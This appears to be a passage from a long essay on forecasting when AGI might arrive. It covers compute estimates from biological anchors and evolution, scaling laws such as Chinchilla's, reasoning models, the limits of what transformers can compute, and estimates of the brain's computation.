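His confidence came partly from having five projects that could fail for different reasons. He later guessed there was a 20% chance that the scaling laws, the measured trends linking compute to performance, would level off within six orders of magnitude. That would probably make OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) fail, but he thought the other three would be mostly unaffected.

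He also argued that anyone convinced that 10^35 FLOP would be enough should take smaller budgets seriously. Someone 80% confident that twelve extra orders of magnitude would suffice should be at least 40% confident that six would. Otherwise they would be claiming to know that the threshold fell in a narrow range of budgets, all far outside anybody's experience. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher writing about the risks of powerful AI, disputed this and settled on about 65% for twelve and 25% for six.

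### Cotra's forecast

Kokotajlo was responding to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the knowledge of 2020, and then when someone would be able to afford it. According to Epoch AI's summary of her report, she treated compute as a key bottleneck so that she could forecast a measurable quantity instead of a series of inventions.

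She based her estimates on comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and gave most of the weight to those that assumed a neural network of about the scale of a human brain. The compute needed to train such a network depends on its horizon, meaning how long it must act before anyone can tell how well it did. If each lesson lasts a year, the same number of lessons takes about 30 million times as much compute as if each lasted a second. Her median estimate was about 3 × 10^34 FLOP for medium horizons and 10^38 FLOP for long ones, where a lesson might last years. She estimated that repeating the computation done by every nervous system in evolutionary history would take about 10^41 FLOP. She gave a 10% probability to all these estimates being too low.

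The median of the whole distribution was about 10^35 FLOP, so Cotra in effect gave a 50% chance that this much compute would suffice, while Kokotajlo gave 90%. *Biological Anchors* reports her forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Kokotajlo calculated that raising Cotra's probability at 10^35 FLOP from 50% to 80% would make her median date about ten years earlier.

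### What evolution proves about search

Natural selection produced minds without understanding them. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments based on this fact. The first is that if a blind process could produce minds, doing so can't be too hard for engineers. This assumes a lot about what engineers can do. The second, which Crystal Nights depends on, is that a fast enough computer could rerun evolution.

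They estimate how much compute that would take. The world has about 10^19 insects. If each has 10^5 neurons, as a fruit fly does, and counting all other animals raises the total tenfold, there are 10^25 neurons. Simulating that many through a billion years of evolution in a single year would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, depending on how detailed the neurons are. Their own inputs, however, put the lower end nearer 10^34. A year at 10^34 FLOP/s is 3 × 10^41 FLOP, close to Cotra's total.

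Crystal Nights would therefore have to be about a million times more efficient than evolution, which was wasteful in many ways. Natural selection didn't favor intelligence in particular, much of it came from contests between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring. A programmer could reward problem-solving directly and make the tests gradually harder. Shulman and Bostrom thought the saving might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude but could find no good basis for an estimate. Their count also leaves out the compute needed to simulate the creatures' surroundings, which evolution didn't have to simulate. They doubted that the savings would be enough to make rerunning evolution practical.

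Intelligence may also have evolved on Earth by luck. Suppose it evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Everyone who looks back at their planet's history will still find that it evolved there, because the other planets have no one to look back. A computer that repeated evolution might then have to simulate 10^1000 planets before intelligence evolved on one.

How much we can learn from our own existence depends on an unsettled question about probability. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random draw from the people who exist. Your existence is then no evidence about the coin, but finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms favours heads by 100 to 1. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that you should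 favour possibilities that contain more people, so tails starts out 100 times as likely, and a low room number brings the odds back to even.

The self-indication assumption favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily over the hypothesis that it has a one-in-10^1000 chance of evolving, by a factor of about 10^1000. This would outweigh almost any evidence biologists could discover. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that we evolved is no evidence either way, so we have to look at facts that our existence did not require.

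The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses, crows and elephants have since evolved memory and tool use separately from us, so evolving these abilities from a simple nervous system probably did not take extraordinary luck.

The timing of human evolution is also evidence about how many unlikely steps intelligence required. Suppose there were several steps that would each normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happened, the habitable time left afterward would be about as long as the typical gap between steps. Earth had roughly a billion years left when humans evolved, which suggests fewer than eight such steps, with probably no more than one in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

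Evolution could still have been lucky in producing life or the first neurons. But a programmer can start with simulated neurons, provided they capture what matters about real ones, so luck in those steps matters less here. The selection effect weakens the argument from evolution but doesn't refute it, and the larger problem for Crystal Nights is still the missing factor of a million. Kokotajlo suggested starting from something as intelligent as a chimpanzee, which OmegaStar might be. Carlsmith replied that reaching a chimpanzee's intelligence was a huge part of the work.

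### Inputs and outcomes

The pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist objected that Kokotajlo's examples describe each project's inputs but leave readers to imagine the results. Skunkworks amounts to the claim that more compute would be useful for engineering simulations. Researchers could have tried a small version of Amp(GPT-7) in 2020, because GPT-3's training budget would have covered 1,600 generations of 1,600 offices making 10,000 calls each. Nobody knew how the results depended on these numbers, so nobody could say whether 1,600 generations would be too few or 50,000 would be enough.

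Kokotajlo accepted that he had left out most of the argument, partly for length and partly because he was uneasy about publishing designs for AGI. His argument was that networks had steadily improved as they grew, and that larger ones had gained abilities the smaller ones lacked, such as learning a task from a few examples. I think this is a reasonable answer for OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7), which are mostly very large trained networks. It doesn't support Skunkworks or Neuromorph, and he later agreed that those two added little to his total.

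### Missing measurements

Neuromorph can also be tried on the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. A commenter calculated that simulating 100 generations of 100 worms, each living for a day, would take 3 × 10^17 FLOP and cost about $3. An H100 chip running at its full rated speed could do it in under three minutes. The commenter asked why, if the method works, nobody had produced a simulated worm as impressive as a real one.

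Kokotajlo answered that he wasn't trying to copy a particular animal, that worms are probably harder to simulate per neuron than people, and that he didn't know whether anyone had tried a search of this kind. The commenter pointed out that a worm 100 times harder would still cost only $300. They expected the human version to fail because a scan leaves so much unspecified that guessing the missing details would produce gibberish, and searching through all the possibilities would take more compute than was available.

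Work on the worm since then fits that explanation. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, but the diagram doesn't give the strength of each connection. In 2024 a team in Beijing presented a simulated worm that wriggles towards food. It has fewer than half of the 302 neurons, and the team adjusted its connection strengths to match recordings from real worms. This is progress, though well short of a whole worm, and it depended more on better measurements than on extra compute. A human brain has roughly 10^14 connections. Ten billion trial brains could try only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of connection strengths, so success would depend almost entirely on what each brain could learn during its simulated year.

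An aerospace engineer made a similar point about Skunkworks. Progress on many problems in that field, such as predicting how propellant sloshes in zero gravity, is limited by a shortage of good experimental data, and adding detail to a simulation doesn't help if it models the wrong behaviour. A system can still learn a surprising amount in simulation, as another commenter argued in reply to a reader who doubted that the creatures in the story "Crystal Nights" could master the outside world so quickly. OpenAI trained the controller of a robot hand entirely on simulated hands whose physical properties varied at random, and it then adapted to a real hand within seconds. This method works when the real system falls within the range of the simulations, but it would not help much if they left out a process that nobody had measured.

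### Yudkowsky's objection to biological comparisons

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects estimating AGI's compute needs from biology. He argues that brains and computers use computation differently, just as they use energy differently, so the FLOP used by a brain or by evolution has no useful connection with the FLOP an AGI would need. A human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Around 2006 he dismissed an evolution-based estimate of about 10^43 operations as far too high. He thought building a mind would take that much computation only if researchers understood nothing about minds, and they were bound to learn something. He didn't foresee which more efficient method they would find.

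This is a better objection to Cotra's dates than to Kokotajlo's claim, which requires only an upper limit on the compute needed. Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, and he was confident that a mind as capable as ours could run on less computation than a brain uses. If biological estimates are predictably too high, they can still serve as upper limits. Holden Karnofsky defends Cotra's method on roughly these grounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

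Another of Yudkowsky's arguments does count against Kokotajlo. Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every two or three years. In that case, Yudkowsky says, researchers using the methods of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program of 2016, with only 8 to 16 times as much compute. He doesn't believe they could have, because in 2006 they were only starting to learn how to train networks with several layers. If he is right, a modest amount of extra compute is a poor substitute for a missing method, though a trillion times more might be enough to make up for one.

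### Which algorithm from 2013?

In a later online discussion, a sceptic asked for an algorithm from 2013 that would have yielded AGI with enough compute, including its inputs, outputs and training. Someone proposed using 10^50 FLOP, more than any real computer could supply, to train the largest network they could, with more than 10^25 parameters, to predict every file people have ever produced, one byte at a time. They would also train it by reinforcement learning to play every game, and finally fine-tune it for whatever task they wanted. The 2013 version would be an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step while updating a running memory, while the 2023 version would resemble GPT-4.

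The proposer gave the 2013 version a 50% chance and the 2023 version about 80%. The sceptic gave the plan 0.0% on a first attempt, even with 10^50 FLOP, which is 10^15 times Kokotajlo's budget. Their disagreement was mainly about how far the network would have to go beyond its data, not about the amount of compute. The proposer thought the files already contained examples of nearly everything people do, but the sceptic had in mind skills that barely appear in them, such as writing a draft, reflecting on it and revising it. The network's only training in writing is to add the next piece of text.

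The proposer's main worry about 2013 was that the network might be extremely capable but nobody would know how to get useful work out of it. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train LLMs to check and revise their own answers. This counts against the sceptic's example, but the training relied on methods that were barely developed in 2013.

### How the forecast has fared

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's assumptions with actual trends. She was close on how much companies would spend and how fast compute would get cheaper, and AI did keep improving as compute grew. Her date now looks too late mainly because she assumed that better algorithms would multiply what each FLOP could achieve by about 1.3 every year, while the real figure has been about 3. She had based her estimate mostly on a single study of image recognition and acknowledged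 spending less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Nostalgebraist had already identified it as a weak point.

"Effective compute", the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, has grown 10.7-fold a year, whereas Cotra expected about 3.6-fold. When John Crox put the measured rates into a 2023 version of her model, the predicted date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander also finds that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared. Critics reply that reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through each hard problem, are such a paradigm.

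None of this shows that the methods of 2020 would have been enough, because better algorithms account for nearly half of the progress, measured in orders of magnitude. Of the 10.7-fold yearly gain, more compute supplied a factor of 3.6 and better algorithms a factor of 3.

In raw FLOP, Kokotajlo's budget is still 200 million times Grok 4's. Closing that gap would take about twelve years of fivefold annual growth, if there were enough electricity. The gap is much smaller in effective compute. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, which covers six of the twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the other six would take until about 2031. The training run would then need about 8 × 10^29 actual FLOP, which eighteen data centres like New Carlisle could supply in a year at full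 rated speed.

By this measure, we have covered half of the twelve orders of magnitude without producing a system that people generally accept as AGI. Someone who initially gave an 80% chance that twelve orders of magnitude would be enough, and a 40% chance that the first six would be, should now put the chance for all twelve at about 67%. The conversion is rough because researchers measure algorithmic progress on things models can already do, and the reductions in compute may not apply to abilities no model has yet. Laboratories have also used most of the extra compute on language models, so we have learned very little about whether Crystal Nights or Neuromorph would work.

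## The view that scaling present methods will suffice

Kokotajlo asked what people could build with more compute than any laboratory can buy. Proponents of scaling make the bolder claim that present methods will reach AGI with compute laboratories can afford. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told students at Stanford in February 2026 that his company had begun with one idea, to push the scaling of deep learning as far as it would go. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reports that he also told second-year students there would be AGI by the time they graduated.

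### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the historical case for this view in *The Bitter Lesson*. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers first built in their own knowledge of the subject, which helped for a while until progress levelled off. The breakthrough then came from a more general method that used far more computation. For example, in a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, some entrants programmed in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. The winners used statistical models, which had less knowledge of speech built in and needed much more computation.

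Sutton concluded that two kinds of method, search and learning, seem to keep improving however much compute they get. He thought the contents of minds, such as our ideas of space and objects, were too complex for anyone to write down. He therefore argued that programmers should build in only methods that let a machine discover such things for itself.

Chess is a more complicated example than he suggested, because Deep Blue owed far more to skipping most of the tree of moves than to faster hardware. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose co-authors include Hutter and Legg, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that brute-force search fails in nearly every non-toy domain, including chess, however much compute it gets. Progress came from shortcuts that made the search more efficient.

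Sutton's lesson is compatible with this, because he wanted machines to find such shortcuts by learning. Leela Chess Zero learned its evaluation function in training, whereas people designed Deep Blue's. Some human design remains even in Sutton's own examples, since he grants that vision networks rely on convolution, which applies the same pattern detector everywhere in an image. The lesson also leaves open which general method to scale, and Sutton doubts that it is the LLM.

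### Why predicting text might require understanding

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, is the best-known statement of the case for LLMs in particular. It appeared in 2020, just after OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, but much the same design. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had specifically trained it to do this. Gwern took this as evidence that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train larger and larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data.

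Gwern's argument depends on what is left to learn after the easy things. Suppose a model predicts text one character at a time and we measure its error in bits per character. He describes roughly these stages.

| Error, in bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling and punctuation |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to occur near each other |
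| 2 | Enough word order for some sentences to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |
| 0.7 | About what people achieve |

To close the last gap in prediction, the model has to get rare cases right, such as that ice cream in a freezer will freeze rather than melt, or that a character who died ten sentences ago is still dead. Getting one of these wrong adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit to the average prediction loss, but a model can't remove all such errors without something that works like knowledge of freezers and death.

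A network that memorised every sum of two six-digit numbers would have to store about 8 × 10^11 of them, which is more than GPT-3 has parameters, whereas the rule for carrying digits takes the same space however long the numbers are. Gwern suggests that a large network contains many competing partial models, and that the ones that memorise learn fastest, but as varied examples accumulate they lose to the ones that calculate.

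For years he had thought this argument logically impeccable but was not persuaded by it, because a method can solve every problem in theory, as AIXI does, and still not work in practice. Extracting the useful signal might have required more text than exists, or networks might have kept absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 changed his mind because it kept improving at the predicted rate.

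### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula for that rate. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted one formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the average, over all tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody could predict text with certainty. The second term is how much the network's limited size adds to the loss, and the third is how much limited data adds. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

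DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). Raising 70 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 4,870, so the second term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.08. The third is 410.7/2,520, or 0.16, and the predicted loss is 1.94. At that loss, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%, compared with 18% for a perfect predictor. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. The table applies the formula to Chinchilla, DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and two imaginary models.

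| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5 × 10^23 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | 1.94 |
| Chinchilla with 100 times as much of both | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10^27 | 1.75 |
| Unlimited network, Chinchilla's data | Unlimited | 1.4 trillion | Unlimited | 1.85 |

The language model Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters but more training text, used about the same compute and predicted text better in all 19 collections tested.

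The last row is the most relevant to whether compute is enough. Even an infinitely large network would only reach a loss of 1.85, because the penalty for limited data remains. The formula assumes that the network sees each token only once. Repeated passes over the same text would lower the loss somewhat further, but compute alone would not bring it down to 1.69.

The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original constants implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had 20. The error arose mainly because the fitting program stopped too early, and rounding made it worse. The new fit restores the ratio of 20, with exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 and a loss floor of 1.82. The floor rose from 1.69,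 an increase of about half the gap that the original fit had implied between Chinchilla's loss and the floor, so the amount of improvement left is far from certain.

Extrapolation adds to the uncertainty. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the formula becomes less accurate the further the predicted model is from the models used to fit it. Although the ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, developers no longer follow it closely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they now deliberately train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run.

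### From loss to abilities

A laboratory could predict the next model's loss exactly and still not know what the model could do. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a certain kind of arithmetic, and learning it raises the model's probability for the right token from 10% to nearly 100%. The loss on those tokens falls by about 2.3, but the average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.0002, too little to notice on a curve. Better guesses about surnames could lower the average just as much without adding any useful ability.

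Smooth improvement can also look like a sudden leap. If a task has ten steps and any mistake means failure, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish the task 11% of the time. At 95% per step it will finish 60% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. Analyses cited by Genewein and colleagues suggest that tests of this kind explain at least some of the sudden gains in ability reported in larger models.

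In 2020 Gwern wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody knew what larger models would learn. The belief that scaling will produce AGI therefore depends on both the scaling law and the assumption, based on the record so far, that useful abilities will keep appearing as the loss falls.

### Learning to search while answering

GPT-3 usually began its answer immediately, and its developers used extra compute mostly for training. Since 2024, laboratories have also trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so extra compute can be used for working on each question as well as for training.

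In reinforcement learning, a model might write 100 solutions to a mathematics problem with a known answer, which a program then checks. If five are correct, training makes the tokens in those five more likely and the tokens in the other 95 less likely. Over many problems, the habits that successful attempts share become more common, such as splitting a problem into parts, checking a result or giving up on an approach that isn't working. The model learns these habits without anyone programming them in, which is the approach Sutton's lesson recommends.

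The result is a kind of learned search. A model that is right 5% of the time could instead make 20 independent attempts, and at least one would be right 64% of the time. But something would have to identify the right one, and no attempt would benefit from the others. In a single chain of reasoning, the model's earlier attempts can guide what it tries next. Training has shaped how the model selects the next attempt, so it wastes less time than a fixed rule such as Levin's.

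Genewein and colleagues argue that a network trained to predict enormous amounts of varied text can be seen as a limited approximation to Solomonoff's predictor, and that adding planning would complete Hutter's design for AIXI. This gives a theoretical reason to think that the present approach could make AI much more capable, though they call such arguments neither complete nor conclusive. They also report that the later stages of training, which often consist of reinforcement learning tasks and carefully chosen data, have begun to use as much compute as general text prediction, or more.

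Learned search needs a reliable way to score attempts, which mathematics and programming often provide. It also needs some attempts to succeed. If the model solves a problem once in a million tries, 100 tries will almost certainly produce no success to reward. Developers can start with easier problems and work up, as long as learning to solve those helps the model solve the hard one.

### What a transformer can compute

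Written reasoning also removes a mathematical limit on transformers. A transformer produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all positions in the text at once. The transformer can therefore do a lot of computation in parallel, but the number of sequential steps per token is fixed, however long the problem is.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC0. These are the problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates can check whether the number of 1s among their inputs reaches a threshold. The proof assumes that the network's numbers have limited precision, as they do in practice.

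Multiplying two numbers belongs to this class, but following a shuffle probably doesn't. If a ball is under one of five cups and someone rearranges the cups according to a long list of instructions, a child could follow the ball, but only by tracking it one rearrangement at a time. Most theorists believe that no circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size could do this for lists of every length, though nobody has proved it.

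If the model can write, it records where the ball is after each rearrangement and starts the next pass from that record. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the benefit depends on how much the model writes. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length, writing adds little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can follow the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, which roughly means problems whose running time stays manageable as they get longer. This answers the objection that transformers are too shallow to reason, at least for models that write out their steps.

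These theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but training still has to find them, and that can be far harder. For example, decrypting a message with a known key takes a short calculation, so there are weights that would decrypt anything encrypted with one particular 128-bit key. But to learn those weights from examples of messages and their encrypted versions, a network would have to break the cipher. For a good cipher, no known method is much faster than trying the 3 × 10^38 possible keys.

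Extra parameters seem to help partly by making a good solution easier to find. Small networks that perform as well as large ones provably exist, as Gwern notes, but researchers often have to train a large network to get that performance.

### The record in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI tracks the progress of this approach with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The index estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so models can be compared even if they took different tests. OpenAI's o1 scored about 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no sign of levelling off.

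FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. At its launch in July 2025, it had 50 problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 problems, after an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all FrontierMath tiers. Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved. The corrections can't explain most of the increase. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been faulty, and the best model's correct answers to all of them had been marked wrong, its true score at launch would still have been under half.

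This is strong evidence against the idea that progress stopped once models had been trained on most of the internet. It is weaker evidence for scaling in the strict sense. Epoch AI found that the index began rising almost twice as fast after April 2024, a few months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which suggests that a change of method contributed. GPT-5's final training run also used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

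Mathematics also suits present methods unusually well, because a program can often check the answers. Altman argued for scaling in a later talk at Stanford, but he also said there that LLMs "seem much worse than people" at very long tasks that need a lot of judgement (The Decoder, *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*).

### Running out of text and money

Laboratories may run out of high-quality text later this decade, according to an estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite. The table's hypothetical model trained on 140 trillion tokens may already need close to all the text they could find. If the scaling law described the only way to improve, the penalty for limited data would then cap performance, however much hardware laboratories added.

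Proponents answer that models can make their own data. Genewein and colleagues think that agents interacting with simulations and the real world might replace human text relatively smoothly. Training today's models on model-generated text can make them worse, but checking solutions and discarding the wrong ones reduces that danger. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, reached superhuman play by playing against itself. It could learn from those games because the rules determined who had won.

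This reply is convincing for mathematics and software, but much less so for subjects where checking takes years, as with theories of ageing, or requires a person's opinion.

With the corrected constants and the best split between parameters and data, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 50 times as much compute. Effective compute is growing about tenfold a year, and at that rate a 50-fold increase takes about 20 months. Genewein and colleagues attribute a factor of 2.5 a year to greater spending, and about 4.5 to cheaper hardware and better algorithms together. If spending stopped growing but hardware and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the 50-fold increase would take about two years and seven months.

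Growth in spending therefore shortens the wait for each such gain by about a year. Whether spending keeps growing depends on revenue. Reuters reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected to burn about $115 billion through 2029. According to The Stanford Daily, Altman's answer to such worries is that there is plenty of capital for a company that can turn a billion dollars this year into three billion next year. A small improvement in loss might be worth such spending if it removes the last errors from a valuable job, but an investor can't use the scaling law to predict whether it will.

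### What the doubters have been asked

Most researchers outside the leading companies have been sceptical. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them in universities, for a report published in March 2025. Of those who answered, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

The result is hard to interpret because the question didn't specify how much compute would be available or what counted as a current approach. Someone who expected AGI from an LLM with a better memory could reasonably have given either answer. Reasoning models were also only about six months old when the report appeared, so the respondents had seen little of what reinforcement learning would add.

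The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* (2026), quoted Altman as saying "I bet there is another new architecture to find" that would be as big a gain as transformers were over LSTMs. Marcus, who has argued since 2022 that scaling would not lead to AGI, saw the remark as a considerable retreat from Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

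Altman was answering a question about which area of AI was undervalued, as OpenAI had been in 2016, and he added that models were finally capable enough to help search for the new architecture. He could expect a better architecture and still think the present one can succeed. Gwern thinks the older networks would probably have worked too, with more compute, and that the main advantage of transformers is efficiency. If the next architecture brings a gain of the same kind, AGI will need less compute, but the new design won't supply anything that present methods lack in principle. In the later talk that The Decoder reported, Altman called betting against the scaling of LLMs "quite misguided".

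Marcus could fairly reply that an efficiency gain of a few orders of magnitude might determine whether AGI is affordable. The AAAI respondents also have support from inside the industry. Genewein and colleagues describe the current approach as text prediction followed by fine-tuning, with reasoning, retrieval and tools added when the model is used, and they report a "relatively broad consensus" that this approach is not enough for human-level AGI.

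### Whether this is still the algorithm of 2020

They distinguish evolutions of the present approach from paradigm shifts, such as a completely new architecture or way of training. They count longer working memory, learning that continues after release and better training for agents as evolutions. They think AGI will require some of these, but they don't conclude that researchers need to start again. Laboratories therefore now act on a version of the scaling view in which large trained networks, plus additions of this sort, will be enough.

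How much has already been added is easiest to see by comparing GPT-3 with the leading systems of 2026.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | Leading systems (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Transformer | Usually a transformer, often using only some of its parameters for each token |
| Training | Predicting text | Predicting text, then reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks |
| Work on a hard question | Usually answers at once | Long written reasoning, sometimes several attempts |
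| Sources of information | Its weights and a short prompt | Also documents, web searches, programs it can run and notes from earlier work |
| Weights after release | Fixed | Normally fixed |

If scaling means increasing only compute, data and model size, laboratories stopped relying on it alone some time ago. Nobody has shown what GPT-3's training method would do with the compute of 2026, and it now seems unlikely that anyone will pay to find out. The other methods that laboratories have added give some support to sceptics who said in 2020 that text prediction alone would not be enough.

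Supporters of scaling can also claim some vindication, because most of the additions to scaling are general methods that turn compute into better answers through search or learning, which is what Sutton had recommended. Gwern also outlined them in 2020, when he imagined a transformer 100 times larger, trained on text, video and images and placed inside an agent that learned to plan across thousands of tasks, including coding. In 2025 he added a note that this was roughly what had happened.

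The scaling view risks becoming impossible to refute, because its supporters can call any successful addition an evolution of present methods. It would be more useful if they said which additions they expect to need and what result would count against their view. Continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new experience, is a good candidate because the last row of the table has barely changed. A system can work on a company's software for a month and save notes about it, but its weights will normally not change in that time.

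## The view that a learning algorithm is still missing

Many researchers who doubt that scaling will produce AGI start from the fact that the brain learns efficiently. People who work on a company's software for a month know it much better by the end, without being retrained, and their brains run on about 20 watts. These researchers think today's learning algorithms are the wrong kind, and that the right one would run on the hardware laboratories already own, or on much less. Judging this claim requires a rough estimate of how much computation a brain does.

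### Counting a brain's operations

Neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, so nobody can directly count a brain's FLOP. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do every mental task a brain can do. In a summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he compares this to working out how many bricks could replace a steel bridge. An estimate might show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a cleverer design could need fewer.

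Carlsmith gives most weight to a count of the brain's signals. Neurons send electrical pulses, or spikes, to other neurons through junctions called synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he thinks an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so spikes arrive at synapses 10^13 to 10^15 times a second. One FLOP per arrival would cover a simple model of the spike's effect on the receiving neuron, and 100 would leave room for complications, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Counting neurons gives the same range, if it takes between 100 and a million FLOP/s to compute when each of the 10^11 neurons fires.

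The count leaves out many chemical signals and other types of cell. Carlsmith thinks most of these are too slow or too imprecise to add much. He is less sure about the changes by which the brain learns.

Another method is to find how much computation a machine needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scale up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He explains in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 10^14. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that he had earlier estimated 10^13 by scaling up by the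 number of neurons instead.

The retina also anticipates movement and adapts to changing light, which Moravec's programs did not do. Neural networks that imitate it more fully need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, though they may do much more arithmetic than the job requires. Carlsmith also made an estimate based on the visual cortex. An image classifier can do part of what the visual cortex does with about 10^10 FLOP/s. To scale that figure up, he had to guess what fraction of the cortex's work the classifier does, and he calls his guesses "very made-up".

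The brain's energy use gives a very loose upper limit on the computation needed to match it. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. At that minimum, the brain's 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second, or roughly 10^21 FLOP a second if each FLOP erases eight bits. The limit isn't strict, because the brain's operations need not resemble FLOP and a computation can in theory erase very little. But several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the real requirement is far lower.

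| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Spikes arriving at synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Moravec's retina programs, scaled up | 10^14 (instructions, not FLOP) |
| Neural networks that imitate the retina, scaled up | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Image classifier compared with the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Energy limit | Up to about 10^21 |

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for the task, and he gives less than a 10% chance that it needs more than 10^21. Both estimates depend on having "the right software, which may be very hard to create".

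### Thirty years of thinking

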